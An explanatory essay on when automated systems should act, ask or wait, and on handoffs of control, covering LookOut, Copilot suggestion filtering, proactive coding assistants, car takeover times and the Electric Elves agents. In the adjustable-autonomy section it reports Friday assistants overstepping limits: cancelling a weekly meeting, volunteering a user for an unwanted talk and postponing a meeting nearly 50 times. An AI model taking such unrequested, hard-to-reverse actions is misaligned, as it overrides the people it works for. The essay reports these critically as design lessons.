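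The threshold probabilities follow from the last column. Waiting and asking have equal value when 1 − 0.8*p* = 0.8, which gives *p* = 0.25. Asking and acting have equal value when 0.1 + 0.9*p* = 0.8, which gives *p* ≈ 0.78. The system should therefore wait below 0.25, ask between 0.25 and 0.78, and act above 0.78. If it could not ask, it would switch from waiting to acting at about 0.53 and would have to guess in the middle range, where guesses are most often wrong. At *p* = 0.5, asking is worth 0.8, compared with 0.6 for waiting and 0.55 for acting.

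Every such threshold has the same form:

threshold = *c* / (*c* + *g*)

Here *c* is how much worse the bolder option is when the person doesn't want help, and *g* is how much better it is when they do. For acting rather than asking, *c* is 0.7 and *g* is only 0.2, because asking already provides most of the benefit, so the system needs to be fairly sure the person wants help before it acts without asking.

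The utilities change with the situation. If the person is busy, a needless question might have a utility of only 0.6. Asking then has an expected utility of 0.6 + 0.2*p*, and the range in which it is the best option shrinks to between about 0.40 and 0.71. The lower threshold rises and the upper one falls because a needless question is now worse. The fall in the upper threshold has the odd result that a busy person gets more unrequested actions. In practice, as Horvitz notes, an unwanted action would probably annoy a busy person more too. If the utility of an unwanted action fell from 0.1 to 0, the upper threshold would rise to 0.75. If the utility of a needless question were below 0.325, with the other values as in the table, asking would never be the best option.

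Horvitz gives other examples of such shifts. An unwanted calendar window obstructs less on a larger screen, so the threshold for acting falls. The threshold also falls when the person is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm.

Horvitz called the three options action, dialog and inaction. The plainer names "act", "ask" and "wait" come from Mutlu's lecture slides on interaction design, *AI as Design Material*. One example in the slides is a watch that detects a fall, asks whether the wearer is all right, and calls the emergency services after 60 seconds. Mutlu describes its threshold for calling as high, but by Horvitz's formula it should be low. If missing a real emergency is 99 times as bad as making a needless call, the watch should call whenever *p*, the probability of a real emergency, exceeds 0.01.

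### LookOut

Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that worked on top of Microsoft's email and calendar software, Outlook. It was a research prototype and, according to Mutlu, never became a product. When the user opened a message, LookOut went through these steps:

1. A classifier estimated from the text the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule an appointment. It was a linear support vector machine, a program that learns how much weight to give each feature of the text. Its first training set was about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar and half not.
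2. LookOut compared this probability with the two thresholds and chose to do nothing, to ask, or to go ahead.
3. If it went ahead, it looked for a date and time in the message, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. It allowed for the date of the message, so that "tomorrow" in an email sent yesterday meant today.

When LookOut could not find an exact time, it showed the most relevant day, week or month instead. Horvitz recommends as a general principle that a system do less, but do it correctly, when it is uncertain. An appointment at the wrong hour has to be undone, but a view of the right week still helps someone who has to finish the job by hand. A less ambitious action therefore has higher utility when the guess is wrong, which lowers the probability needed to justify it.

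In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud and listened for replies such as "sure" or "go away". If no reply came, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer for an answer when the probability was higher, or when it heard the user say "hmmm". Users could summon LookOut with an icon, so they could correct a wrong decision to wait with one click. They could also enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

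Even a correct offer can come too soon, while the user is still reading. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before they opened the scheduling service by hand. The delay they preferred increased with message length along an S-shaped curve, slowly for short messages and faster for medium ones, and then levelled off. The chart of one user's data covers messages of up to 2,500 bytes (roughly 400 words) and delays of up to ten seconds. LookOut timed its offers using a default curve of this kind, but it could also learn a curve for the individual user or wait for a fixed time that the user chose.

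The paper describes a design and does not compare people working with and without LookOut. Evidence that such calculations help has to come from later systems.

### The cost of interruption and the value of delay

A wait need not be permanent. The system can often deliver the same help or message a few minutes later, when the person has less to lose by looking up. Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, in *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication*, apply this to alerts, treating attention as a scarce resource on which every alert draws. In simplified form, their rule is

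net value of alerting now = value if seen now − value if seen later − cost of disruption

Suppose an email announcing a change of meeting room is worth $5 to its recipient now and $4 in 20 minutes, when she would check her inbox anyway. If breaking her concentration costs $2, alerting her is worth $5 − $4 − $2 = −$1, and the system should leave the message in the inbox. But if the meeting starts in 10 minutes, the message will be worthless by the time she checks. The alert is then worth $5 − $0 − $2 = $3, and the system should interrupt.

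Horvitz and colleagues built this rule into the Notification Platform, a program that decided whether and how to deliver a person's incoming messages. It used the person's calendar, computer activity, head position and the sound in the room to estimate which of about 15 states of attention they were in, such as concentrating alone or talking in the office. For each message, it compared every way of delivering it on every device, from a silent thumbnail to a large window with a loud sound. It allowed for the chance that the person would miss the alert, and picked the option with the highest net value in dollars. Most messages on a sample screen had a negative value, so the program held them back.

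They also describe *bounded deferral*, in which a device waits for a good moment to deliver a message but delivers it by a set deadline even if no such moment comes. Suppose an interruption costs $2 during concentrated work and $0.20 during a pause, and the message loses $0.10 of its value each minute. Waiting for a pause cuts the cost of the interruption by $1.80, so it is worthwhile if the pause comes in less than 18 minutes.

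It is hard to recognise a good moment to interrupt someone. Shamsi Iqbal and Brian Bailey studied *breakpoints*, the boundaries between one unit of work and the next. A person who has just finished a paragraph or a calculation has less to hold in mind than someone halfway through, and so should lose less by stopping. Designers like breakpoints because software can detect many of them without cameras or microphones. Programming has many breakpoints, so it is a convenient place to test the idea.

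### Choosing which code suggestions to show

In 2022 GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, followed a very simple rule of suggesting code whenever the programmer paused typing (*Reading Between the Lines*, 2022). Barke, James and Polikarpova report in *Grounded Copilot* (2022) that three of their participants had switched Copilot off before the study, partly because its constant suggestions distracted them.

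Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, looked for a better rule. The team included Horvitz, and it adapted his calculation by measuring utility in the programmer's time. A suggestion is worth showing if it saves more time than it takes to check. Provided that writing the code takes longer than correcting an accepted suggestion, the threshold for the probability of acceptance is

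(time to check + time spent waiting for the suggestion) / (time to write the code − time to correct the suggestion)

For example, suppose a suggestion takes 1 second to arrive and 5 to check. If the user would need 40 seconds to write the code by hand or 10 to correct the suggestion, the threshold is 6/30 = 0.20. For a simple line that takes 15 seconds to write or 5 to correct, the threshold is 6/10 = 0.60. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is therefore worth showing in the first case but not in the second.

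Mozannar and colleagues could not apply the formula directly because they could not predict the times it requires. Their best model of checking time explained only 13% of the variation. They therefore predicted just whether the programmer would accept a suggestion, and hid only those the programmer would almost certainly reject. Before Copilot generates a suggestion, a first model uses the code and the programmer's recent behaviour to decide whether to show one. If that model is not confident, Copilot generates the suggestion and a second model decides whether to show it.

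They tested this on two weeks of records from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who had seen about 169,000 suggestions and accepted roughly one in five. At a cautious setting, the method would have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. For every 1,000 suggestions, programmers would have had 253 fewer to look at, including about 13 that they had accepted. A less cautious setting would have hidden 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%. Although that rejection rate is only slightly lower, this setting would have hidden about 46 of the 225 suggestions per 1,000 that programmers accepted, or about one in five.

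The gain in acceptance is also smaller than the paper reports. At the bolder setting it gives a rise from 22.5% to 45.6%, which Mozannar and colleagues themselves expect to be too high. The method would have hidden some accepted suggestions, equal to 4.6% of all suggestions shown, but their formula deducts only 4.6% of the accepted ones. With that corrected, 471 of every 1,000 suggestions would still have been shown, and 179 of those, or 38%, would have been accepted. This is still a considerable improvement, but it was calculated from old records. Nobody in the test worked with the filter, so the test cannot show whether programmers would have finished sooner.

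A smaller data set, from the team's earlier study, indicates that the same suggestion can be welcome or useless depending on what the programmer is doing. In that study, 21 programmers reviewed recordings of their work and labelled what they had been doing when each of 1,096 suggestions appeared, such as thinking or checking documentation. A model predicted acceptance correctly 61.9% of the time without these labels and 83.6% of the time with them. The programmers applied the labels afterwards, which may overstate the second model's accuracy, but the difference is large. Little of what the labels describe can be inferred from a record of keystrokes.

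### Programming assistants that make the first move

Copilot's suggestions are easy to ignore because they vanish if the programmer keeps typing. An assistant that sends messages or edits code interrupts more. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of such an assistant, all based on GPT-4. One responded only to requests. Another, CodeGhost, also offered help and changed code on its own initiative. The third, Codellaborator, did the same but showed what it was working on with a visible cursor and status messages, and let users attach conversations to particular lines of code. Eighteen computer science students each used all three versions, spending up to 30 minutes on a small Python project with each.

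| | On request only | CodeGhost | Codellaborator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to take in a response | 34.5 s | 19.8 s | 18.7 s |
| Sense of disruption (1 to 7) | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

The students understood responses faster when the assistant took the initiative, but they did not finish the projects significantly faster. They also found both of the more active versions more disruptive. The visible cursor may have reduced the disruption a little, although the difference between CodeGhost and Codellaborator was not statistically significant.

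Pu and colleagues recorded 398 occasions on which the assistant started the interaction. Students took up the help on 53% of them, ignored or missed it on 35%, and found it disruptive on 12%. They took it up most often after pasting several lines of code (73%), writing a comment (69%) or running the program (67%). They ignored about half of the offers made just after they had completed a block of code. Completing a block is as much a breakpoint as completing a run, but the assistant often had nothing to add beyond acknowledging the code and asking whether the student needed more help. After a run, there was usually some output to discuss.

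The students said they disliked interruptions most while writing planned code. Writing code accounted for 18 disruptions, more than any other activity, but also for 38% of all interactions, so its rate of about 5 disruptions per 100 interactions was close to the study's average. Debugging had only about 1.5 per 100, perhaps because a student with a failing program usually wants help.

A field study offers evidence from professional work. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, observed 15 developers for five days on their own projects, using an assistant in an editor made by the software company JetBrains. It offered to improve their code at three moments:

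- after a *commit*, when a developer saves a finished set of changes to the project's history. Developers opened 52% of these 155 offers.
- after an ambiguous request to the assistant. They opened 46% of these 35 offers.
- after they had declined an edit by the assistant. They opened 31% of these 39 offers and dismissed 62%.

Kuo and colleagues conclude that developers are more receptive to offers of help at the boundaries of their work than in the middle of it. Developers opened offers more often after commits than after declining an edit, which fits that view, but someone who has just declined an edit may not want another, whatever the timing. Ambiguous requests also come in the middle of a task, yet developers opened the offers made then almost as often as those made after commits. The kind of help offered also differed across the three moments. To isolate the effect of timing, a study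 would have to make the same offer at randomly chosen moments.

A few developers may also have produced much of the pattern, since the 229 offers went to 18 computers, of which only 8 were still active on the fifth day. Opening an offer is a weak sign of its value, since only 27% of the participants rated the suggestions as reliable.

In a field study, Kuo and colleagues found that developers took an average of 45 seconds to respond to suggestions the assistant initiated and 101 seconds to respond to those they requested. These averages include only suggestions that developers went on to accept or copy, so they leave out any time spent on bad ones. Pu and colleagues found a similar difference. Well-timed help may be easier to understand, but people may also tend to request help with harder questions.

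### Help after a pause

A student who pauses for a long time may be thinking rather than stuck. Codellaborator and CodeGhost offered help after 30 seconds without activity, on the assumption that an idle student had little on their mind. This worked poorly. Students said they usually spent long pauses thinking through a design or a problem, and would rather ask for help once they had failed to solve it themselves.

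Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, had better results when people chose how long the system waited before acting. They gave 66 people a series of Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars out of the way to let a red car leave the board. Each puzzle came with a budget of $3, which fell by 1 cent per second and by 5 cents for every move the system made. Participants received a bonus based on what they had left. One group of 22 had no help. Another could press a button to ask for a number of moves. The third set a timer before each puzzle so that the system would make, for example, five moves after ten seconds of inactivity. Any action by the participant reset the timer. The moves came from a search program that always found the shortest solution, so the system was equally competent in both groups that had help.

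The three groups made similar progress. The two groups with help wasted fewer moves, but the help cost money, and the timer group finished with significantly less of its budget than the group without help. The timer group rated the system's helpfulness at 5.0 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the button group, and the quality and sufficiency of its help at 4.8, compared with 3.8.

Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that the way help arrives affects how people feel about it, whatever its effect on the result. The evidence is weak. Neither difference in ratings is statistically significant until it is adjusted for how often people used help or how far they got, and the type of help could have influenced both of these. Luo and colleagues also tested five scales with three such adjustments each, so one or two significant results could have arisen by chance. The safer conclusion is that the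 timer did not make people feel they had lost control. Some people with the button wanted the system to step in when they were stuck, and one person with the timer wanted a button.

In the button group, people's pauses before pressing the button were typically longer than about 92% of the other gaps between their actions. So people who want help have usually paused for a long time, but most long pauses could still have other causes. Suppose a player pauses 100 times and wants help during 5 of those pauses, 4 of which are among the 10 longest. The chance that the player wants help during a long pause is then 40%. With the utilities in the first table, that is high enough for the system to ask but far too low for it to act.

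People accepted the timer even though it acted without asking. They had chosen the delay, could stop the moves at any time, and lost money for every second they spent thinking. The students had not chosen any of the timing and had less reason to hurry. Luo and colleagues' result therefore supports letting people set the rule, much as LookOut's users could set its thresholds, but it does not show that a system can infer from a pause alone when to step in.

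People also differ in when they want help. In the group without help, 10 of the 12 people who planned their moves in advance said they would prefer help on request, while 5 of the 9 who worked by trial and error would have preferred it after failed attempts. A single delay for everyone would therefore suit one of these groups badly.

### Utilities, probabilities and silence

Horvitz's calculation is only as good as its utilities, which nobody can observe directly. The Notification Platform gave users default penalties for interruptions and sliders to adjust them, but few people can say whether a needless question is worth 0.8 or 0.7. If asking someone who wants help is worth 0.9 instead of 0.8, the threshold for acting rises from 0.78 to about 0.88. Mistakes near a threshold lose little, however, because the two options are almost equally good there. At *p* = 0.80, a system that wrongly used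 the lower threshold would act, for an expected utility of 0.82, when asking would have given 0.88. Large errors in the utilities are more serious, and so are substitute measures that reward the wrong thing.

Acceptance is one such stand-in. Mozannar and colleagues used 164 programming problems with known solutions to test what would happen if a system chose suggestions by their probability of acceptance. Once the system had at least one line of the solution, the suggestion most likely to be accepted covered no more than the first fifth of the remaining code for more than 60 of the problems. For at least 40, it was a single *token*, the word or fragment of a word that a language model produces at each step. Programmers are more likely to accept a short suggestion because it contains less that could be wrong, but it also saves them less work.

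The probabilities can be wrong as well. A classifier is *calibrated* if the user wants help with 80% of the messages to which it assigns a probability of 0.8. If the true figure is 60%, a system using the first table will act and achieve 0.64, although asking would achieve 0.80. A training set like LookOut's can easily cause this error. Half of its messages concerned the calendar, but in a real inbox perhaps one in ten does. A score of 0.8 on the balanced set means odds of 4 to 1. With relevant messages outnumbered 9 to 1, the odds become 4 to 9, or a probability of 0.31. Unless the designer corrects for this, the system will open the calendar in many cases where it should only ask.

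LookOut could correct some of its errors by continuing to learn from the user. It marked a message as relevant if the user opened the calendar soon afterwards. But learning from behaviour is difficult because a person who ignores an offer may still have needed it. They may have missed it or been too busy to answer. Developers who tried an early version of the JetBrains assistant often rejected suggestions because they had moved on to another task, not because they disapproved. Even a suggestion that someone reads and rejects can help. In *Grounded Copilot*, one such suggestion alerted a programmer to a case they had not considered.

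A system that counts every ignored offer as unwanted can stop offering help that people want. Suppose a person accepts 20 offers out of 100 and ignores 80, but would have liked help on 15 of the occasions they ignored. They wanted help 35% of the time, which is above the 25% threshold for asking, but the system records 20% and stops offering. It then collects no more answers that could correct the estimate. The assistant that Pu and colleagues tested had a mild form of this risk, since it added 30 seconds to its delay each time a student ignored an offer made during a pause.

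How a system should respond to silence also depends on the stakes. LookOut's character withdrew if the user did not answer, which is reasonable when the user can still open the calendar by hand. Mutlu's watch calls for help if a person who has fallen does not answer, because they may be unable to.

Designers can reduce the problem by recording dismissed and ignored offers separately, as Kuo and colleagues did, and by occasionally making an offer when the estimate is below the threshold. They can also let the person summon help, for example with LookOut's icon or the keyboard shortcut that Mozannar and colleagues recommend for revealing a hidden suggestion. If someone summons help just after the system has chosen to wait, the estimate was probably too low, though this method detects only needs that people notice themselves.

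## Handing control to a person in time, and taking it back

In a handoff, the system has been doing the work and is about to stop, so if the person does not respond in time, nobody is in control. Someone who ignores an offer of help usually loses little, because they were already doing the work themselves.

When a self-steering car approaches roadworks, a complete handoff has six steps:

1. The car detects that it is nearing a limit, such as a stretch without lane markings.
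2. It alerts the driver.
3. The driver looks up and works out what is happening.
4. The driver takes control.
5. The driver steadies the situation, for example by braking or changing lane.
6. The car and the driver confirm that the driver is now in control.

The *time budget* runs from the alert to the moment the car reaches its limit. The *takeover time* runs from the alert to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, so it covers steps 3 and 4. The remaining time has to be enough for step 5.

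### Covering the slowest drivers

Handoffs can fail even when drivers' average takeover time is much shorter than the warning time. Suppose a car gives 8 seconds of warning. If 5 drivers in 100 take 10 seconds each to take over and the other 95 average 2.6 seconds, the overall average is about 3 seconds, but at least 5% of handoffs fail.

The real failure rate would probably be above 5%, because anyone who takes between 8 and 9 seconds also misses the limit, and a driver who takes 7 seconds has one second left to brake or change lane.

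The warning therefore has to be long enough for slow drivers, not just average ones. But no warning is long enough for a driver who has fainted, so the car must also be able to stop or do something else safe if nobody responds. If 5% of drivers respond too late and the car then stops safely 99 times in 100, a handoff leaves nobody in control once in 2,000 times instead of once in 20.

If the driver does not take over, the car also needs time to stop. At 130 km/h it covers 36 metres a second, so it must detect a stationary obstacle 289 metres ahead to give 8 seconds of warning. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 163 metres to stop, so it would have to start braking within 3.5 seconds of the alert, before many drivers had taken over. To leave the driver the full 8 seconds before braking, it would have to detect the obstacle 452 metres ahead. It can regain some of this time by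 slowing down as soon as it gives the alert.

### What lengthens takeover time

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of evidence, pooling 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 mean takeover times, which averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The table shows how much the mean changed when researchers changed one condition and kept the others the same.

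| Condition | Change in mean takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A longer time budget | +1.35 s | Six studies or more |
| A handheld device, such as a phone | +1.33 s | Six studies or more |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 s | Six studies or more |
| Taking over for the second time, not the first | −1.00 s | Six studies or more |
| Eyes closed before the alert | +1.19 s | Five studies or fewer |
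| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | Five studies or fewer |
| A driver who could anticipate the alert | −0.54 s | Five studies or fewer |
| An alert by sound or vibration, not by sight alone | −1.41 s | Five studies or fewer |

Age made no consistent difference, perhaps because older drivers take over promptly out of caution.

Drivers take longer to take over when they are given more time, which shows that takeover time depends on willingness as well as ability. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seats first. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, lists an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which the mean takeover time was 2.07 seconds with a 3-second budget and 3.08 seconds with a 15-second one. After an average takeover, drivers therefore had about 12 seconds left to steady the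 car with the longer budget, compared with about 1 second with the shorter one.

The pooled averages probably make ordinary drivers look too fast. In most of the studies, each person took part in several conditions, and people were about a second faster the second time. A driver whose car has steered itself for months without trouble is taking over for the first time, and may have stopped paying attention. The means also left out participants who never reacted. On the other hand, only five of the studies used a real car, and people may react more slowly in simulators because they are in no danger. Liang and colleagues calculate a much shorter average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, but those drivers were probably trained testers who were watching the road.

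Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to set a safe time budget, because the risk of collision depends on the slowest responses. They found that conditions with a higher mean also had a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82), so a phone that adds 1.3 seconds to the average probably adds more for the slowest drivers. They recommend banning handheld devices wherever takeovers can be urgent, and expect preparing and training drivers to help more than new kinds of alert.

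### Hands on the wheel

Some researchers measure takeover time up to the moment the driver is physically ready, for example with both hands back on the wheel. Others measure it up to the driver's first meaningful input, usually defined as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. Liang and colleagues prefer the second measure. A driver can grip the wheel before noticing a lorry in the next lane. The time drivers take to get physically ready also varies little between kinds of situation, which suggests that the movement is closer to a reflex than to a decision.

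A startled driver who wrenches the wheel will also pass the test of turning it by 2 degrees, without necessarily understanding the situation. Several studies in the meta-analysis found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously, so a short takeover time can be a sign of danger. Many experiments give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over, but Gold and colleagues tested this interval in 2013 and found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation around them. A car that also tracked the driver's eyes could at least check whether they had looked at the road before steering.

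To leave time for understanding, Liang and colleagues divide the budget in two:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

One experiment in their review tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the researchers' limit. By that standard, the hypothetical car, which gives 8 seconds of warning, would suit only drivers who take over within 4 seconds.

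Liang and colleagues suggest a longer buffer, of two to three times the takeover time. They base this on ten studies in which drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended budgets left an average of 6 seconds after that. But in eight of the ten, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested or an even longer one. The 6-second average may therefore reflect which budgets researchers chose to test as much as what drivers need.

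A warning can also come too early. Drivers may take it for a false alarm, and handing over long before the limit wastes time in which the car could still drive. Liang and colleagues expect results to improve as warning time increases and then decline gently, but they have not measured this. The best warning time may also differ between drivers, since the older people in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15.

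They therefore propose that the car predict how long the driver will need to take over, based on the traffic, the position of the driver's hands and where the driver is looking. Someone reading a phone in heavy traffic would get an earlier warning than someone watching an empty road. The prediction will sometimes be wrong, most dangerously when a driver looks alert but is not, so a car that adjusts its warning time still needs a safe action to take if the driver does not take over in time.

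### UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157, the international rule for cars that keep their lane without the driver's help, came into force on 22 January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). Amendments in force since 4 January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on changing lanes and on minimal-risk manoeuvres (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2021).

Under the text of the regulation on MarkLines, the active system is responsible for every situation, including failures. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a *transition demand*. If the driver does not respond appropriately, the car must be able to bring itself to a stop, which is called a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*. The driver can override the system at any time. On-board displays that the driver was using for something other than driving, such as watching a film, must switch off as soon as the transition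 demand begins.

The regulation requires the safe action that the invented car lacked. Its rule on displays removes one distraction, but it doesn't stop the driver from holding a phone, which experiments suggest delays a takeover more than a visual task that leaves the hands free. Stopping is also risky, because a stationary car in a motorway lane is an obstacle. A car that can change lane has a better chance of reaching the hard shoulder before it stops.

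### Transferring a telephone call

When a telephone system hands over too late, callers lose time and patience but are not hurt. Its designer can therefore aim for the shortest average call, though a similar goal would be dangerous in a car. In *Complementary computing*, Horvitz and Paek (2007) developed such a policy for VoiceDialer, Microsoft's internal directory service. Callers said a name, and the system searched for it among more than 20,000 entries. In about 60,000 recorded calls, the system connected 45% of callers by itself. A quarter asked for a receptionist, and 13% hung up. The system transferred the rest to a receptionist after failing to find the name or making too many mistakes.

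VoiceDialer allowed at most four steps before it gave up. In each step, the caller said something and the system tried to recognise it. Horvitz and Paek wanted the system to reconsider at every step whether to transfer the call. They trained statistical models on the recorded calls to predict, at each step, how likely each outcome was and how long the call would last if it ended that way. The models' inputs included the speech recogniser's confidence in its guesses, whether the same name kept appearing among them, and whether the caller had pressed a key.

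For callers who did not hang up, the models predicted the outcome correctly 90% of the time at the first step, 80% at the second, 75% at the third and 82% at the fourth. Always guessing the most common outcome would have been 13 to 23 percentage points less accurate, depending on the step.

The policy transfers a call when staying with the system would take longer than going to a receptionist at once. Waiting time enters on both sides of the comparison, because a caller whom the system fails will join the same queue later. In simplified form, let *m* be the expected further time with the system, *q* the probability that it will connect the caller without help, and *W* the time needed to wait for a receptionist and get an answer. The system should transfer the call if

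*m* + (1 − *q*)*W* > *W*, which is the same as *W* < *m* / *q*

Suppose *m* is 30 seconds and *q* is 0.6. The system should then transfer the caller if a receptionist could help within 50 seconds. If the wait is 90 seconds, the system should continue the call itself. If it then mishears the name, so that *q* falls to 0.3 and *m* rises to 36 seconds, the threshold rises to 120 seconds and the system should transfer the caller despite the 90-second wait.

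Horvitz and Paek tested the policy by simulation on recorded calls not used for training. It transferred callers immediately when receptionists were free, and left more of them with the system as the assumed wait grew. With assumed waits of 20, 40 and 60 seconds, the policy reduced both the average length of calls and the variation in their length.

The policy was tested in simulations, not on live calls. Two of the simulations counted only callers who had eventually gone to a receptionist anyway, and an earlier transfer was likely to save those callers time. The calculation also assumes that receptionists always give the right answer at once and that one more transfer does not noticeably lengthen the queue. If the policy sent every caller to a receptionist whenever one was free, the receptionists would soon be busy and callers would wait longer. The policy would respond to the longer wait,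 but the real saving could be smaller than the simulated one.

The models can also learn from new calls. VoiceDialer's accuracy dropped when employees joined or left and nobody updated its pronunciations. A policy trained on recent calls would transfer callers sooner if the system began failing more often, whereas a fixed limit on mistakes would stay the same.

### Asking, buying time and taking the decision back

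A software assistant that needs an answer from one particular person may not be able to predict whether that person will reply. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) describe this problem in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. They faced it with the Electric Elves, a team of assistants that their research group at the University of Southern California used for more than six months. Each member of the group had an assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch or offer its user as a speaker. Friday's hardest task was to decide whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user was usually the better judge, but colleagues could be sitting in the meeting room while Friday waited for a reply.

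In the first version, Friday learned from examples when to ask, and then waited indefinitely for an answer. The researchers added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday made the decision itself. This worked better on the whole but led to some serious mistakes. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

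Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handoff with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence in which the system can ask the person, wait, extend the deadline, ask someone else or take the decision back. In their notation, H(5)A gives the human five minutes and then lets the agent decide, and D marks a step that extends the deadline, such as postponing a meeting. The best sequence depends on how good each party's decision would be, how likely the person is to reply by a given time, how much the delay harms everyone else, and how much disruption a D step causes.

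In an invented example, a meeting is due to start and Friday's user has not replied. The user's decision would be worth 10 points more than Friday's, but the people in the room lose 5 points for every minute they wait. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes loses 3 points and sends them back to their desks. If the user still has not replied when the 15 minutes are up, Friday decides. A reply is equally likely in any minute, however long the user has been silent.

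| Average time to reply | Expected loss if Friday waits | If it postpones once | If it decides now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2.5 | 3.0 | 10 |
| 5 minutes | 25 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 1 hour | 300 | 10.8 | 10 |

Friday should wait for the fast user, postpone for the second and decide at once for the slow one. Postponing helps the second user most, because the fast user doesn't need the extra time and the slow one probably won't reply before it runs out. The second user's average reply time is the one Scerri and colleagues give for users at their desks, and the slow user's is the one they give for users whom Friday could reach only on a handheld computer. The best strategy could therefore change when a user left the office, which is why a fixed five-minute limit failed.

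The example also shows when a time limit makes sense. If each minute of waiting does the same harm and is equally likely to bring a reply, a system that was right to wait at first is right to keep waiting, because the expected remaining wait has not changed. It should take the decision back only if waiting becomes more harmful or a reply becomes less likely, and both often happen once a meeting is due to start.

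To choose among sequences, Scerri and colleagues used a *Markov decision process*, a standard method for planning a series of actions whose results are uncertain. Planning ahead lets the system choose one long postponement over several short ones when that would annoy people less. The new version made thousands of decisions over several months. The researchers describe these as consistently sensible, though they were judging their own system. Users still wanted guarantees, so the researchers let them forbid particular actions or require Friday to hand over control in particular circumstances.

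The action a system takes when time runs out matters as much as how long it waits. If it must act without an answer, it should prefer an action that the person can still reverse or correct. An early version of the software agent Friday cancelled a meeting, which was hard to undo. Postponing the meeting would have left the user free to decide later.

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* wants to bring these strategies to present-day software agents.

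The 2026 paper suggests using them to decide when an agent should act, request information, seek authorisation or return control. The calculation would then have to include whether the agent can undo an action and what it has permission to do. This proposal has not been tested. The paper also says that an agent should respect the limits its user has chosen, even if it could earn more freedom.

### What a handoff message must contain

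An email, like a chime in a car, can go unnoticed, and Scerri and colleagues point out that a user may then be responsible for a decision without knowing it. The message has to tell the person what they need to act on, and the system has to receive confirmation that they have accepted control.

| The message should make clear | In a car | In a meeting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What the person must do | Steer and brake | Say whether they will attend |
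| By when | Within 10 seconds | By 3.05 pm |
| Why | The right-hand lane is closed ahead | Four people are waiting |
| What the system is doing meanwhile | Steering and slowing down | Keeping the meeting open |
| What it will do without an answer | Stop the car | Postpone to 3.20 pm |
| How both will know the handoff is complete | The driver steers, and the display and a tone confirm it | The user replies, and the assistant confirms the reply |

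A driver has no time to listen to all this, because a 20-word sentence spoken at 150 words a minute takes 8 seconds, which is all the time available in the example of the invented car. The car should start with a sound or vibration and a word or two, and display the rest where the driver will look next. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, alerts that indicated the direction of the hazard did not shorten the average takeover. They may still help a driver choose the right manoeuvre, which takeover time does not measure.

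When a handoff is slower, the system's message to the person can include more. A receptionist who sees which names the system has already tried can spare the caller from starting again. The message should also list any settings the system has changed, since the person may assume the old ones still apply, as the pilots did with their altitude limits.

### When each party thinks the other is in control

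Handback can fail even when both parties work as designed. Suppose a driver has passed the roadworks and presses a button to return control to the car. The car cannot yet detect enough lane markings, so it does not take over and shows a small grey symbol. The driver remembers pressing the button, lets go of the wheel and picks up a phone. The driver believes the car is steering, but the car's software still registers the driver as in control. At 130 km/h, the car travels 108 metres in three seconds with nobody steering.

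The opposite mistake is also possible, where the driver and the car both act as if they are in control. For example, the driver may steer left around an obstacle while the car steers right to stay in its lane.

To prevent most of this confusion, whoever has control should keep it until the other has visibly accepted it. In a handback, the driver asks the car to take over, and the car checks that it can cope, signals acceptance and begins to steer. The driver lets go only after that. If the signal does not come, the driver is still in control, and the car should sound a warning if it detects that the driver's hands have left the wheel. In a handoff, the car keeps steering until the driver takes over, or else it stops. It must be able to do this even after a fault, so it needs backup steering and braking equipment to stop safely.

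The car also has to recognise when the driver has accepted control. If a light touch on the wheel counts as a takeover, a driver who reaches for a drink may switch the system off without noticing. But a car that requires a firm pull will resist a driver who is trying to avoid a crash, although Regulation No. 157 allows the driver to override at any time. A designer can reduce this conflict by making the car yield at once to any firm input, but respond to a light touch by sounding a tone and continuing to steer until the driver gives a clearer sign.

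After a crash, investigators need to know who was in control. Liang and colleagues expect legal disputes to depend heavily on the car's data recorder and call for a standard way to interpret its records. A record of only whether the system was on or off would not capture the failure with the grey symbol. The recorder should also log each request, each refusal and what the car displayed at the time.

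Even when every handoff to the driver works, the car can take control back too soon. If the lane markings disappear six times in ten kilometres and the car resumes control after each gap, the driver faces six handoffs. If the driver has an independent 5% chance of taking longer than 9 seconds to respond each time, the chance of at least one slow response is about 26%. The car should therefore wait until the markings have been continuous for some distance before it offers to steer again. If its map shows more gaps ahead, it should leave the driver in control until the last one is past.

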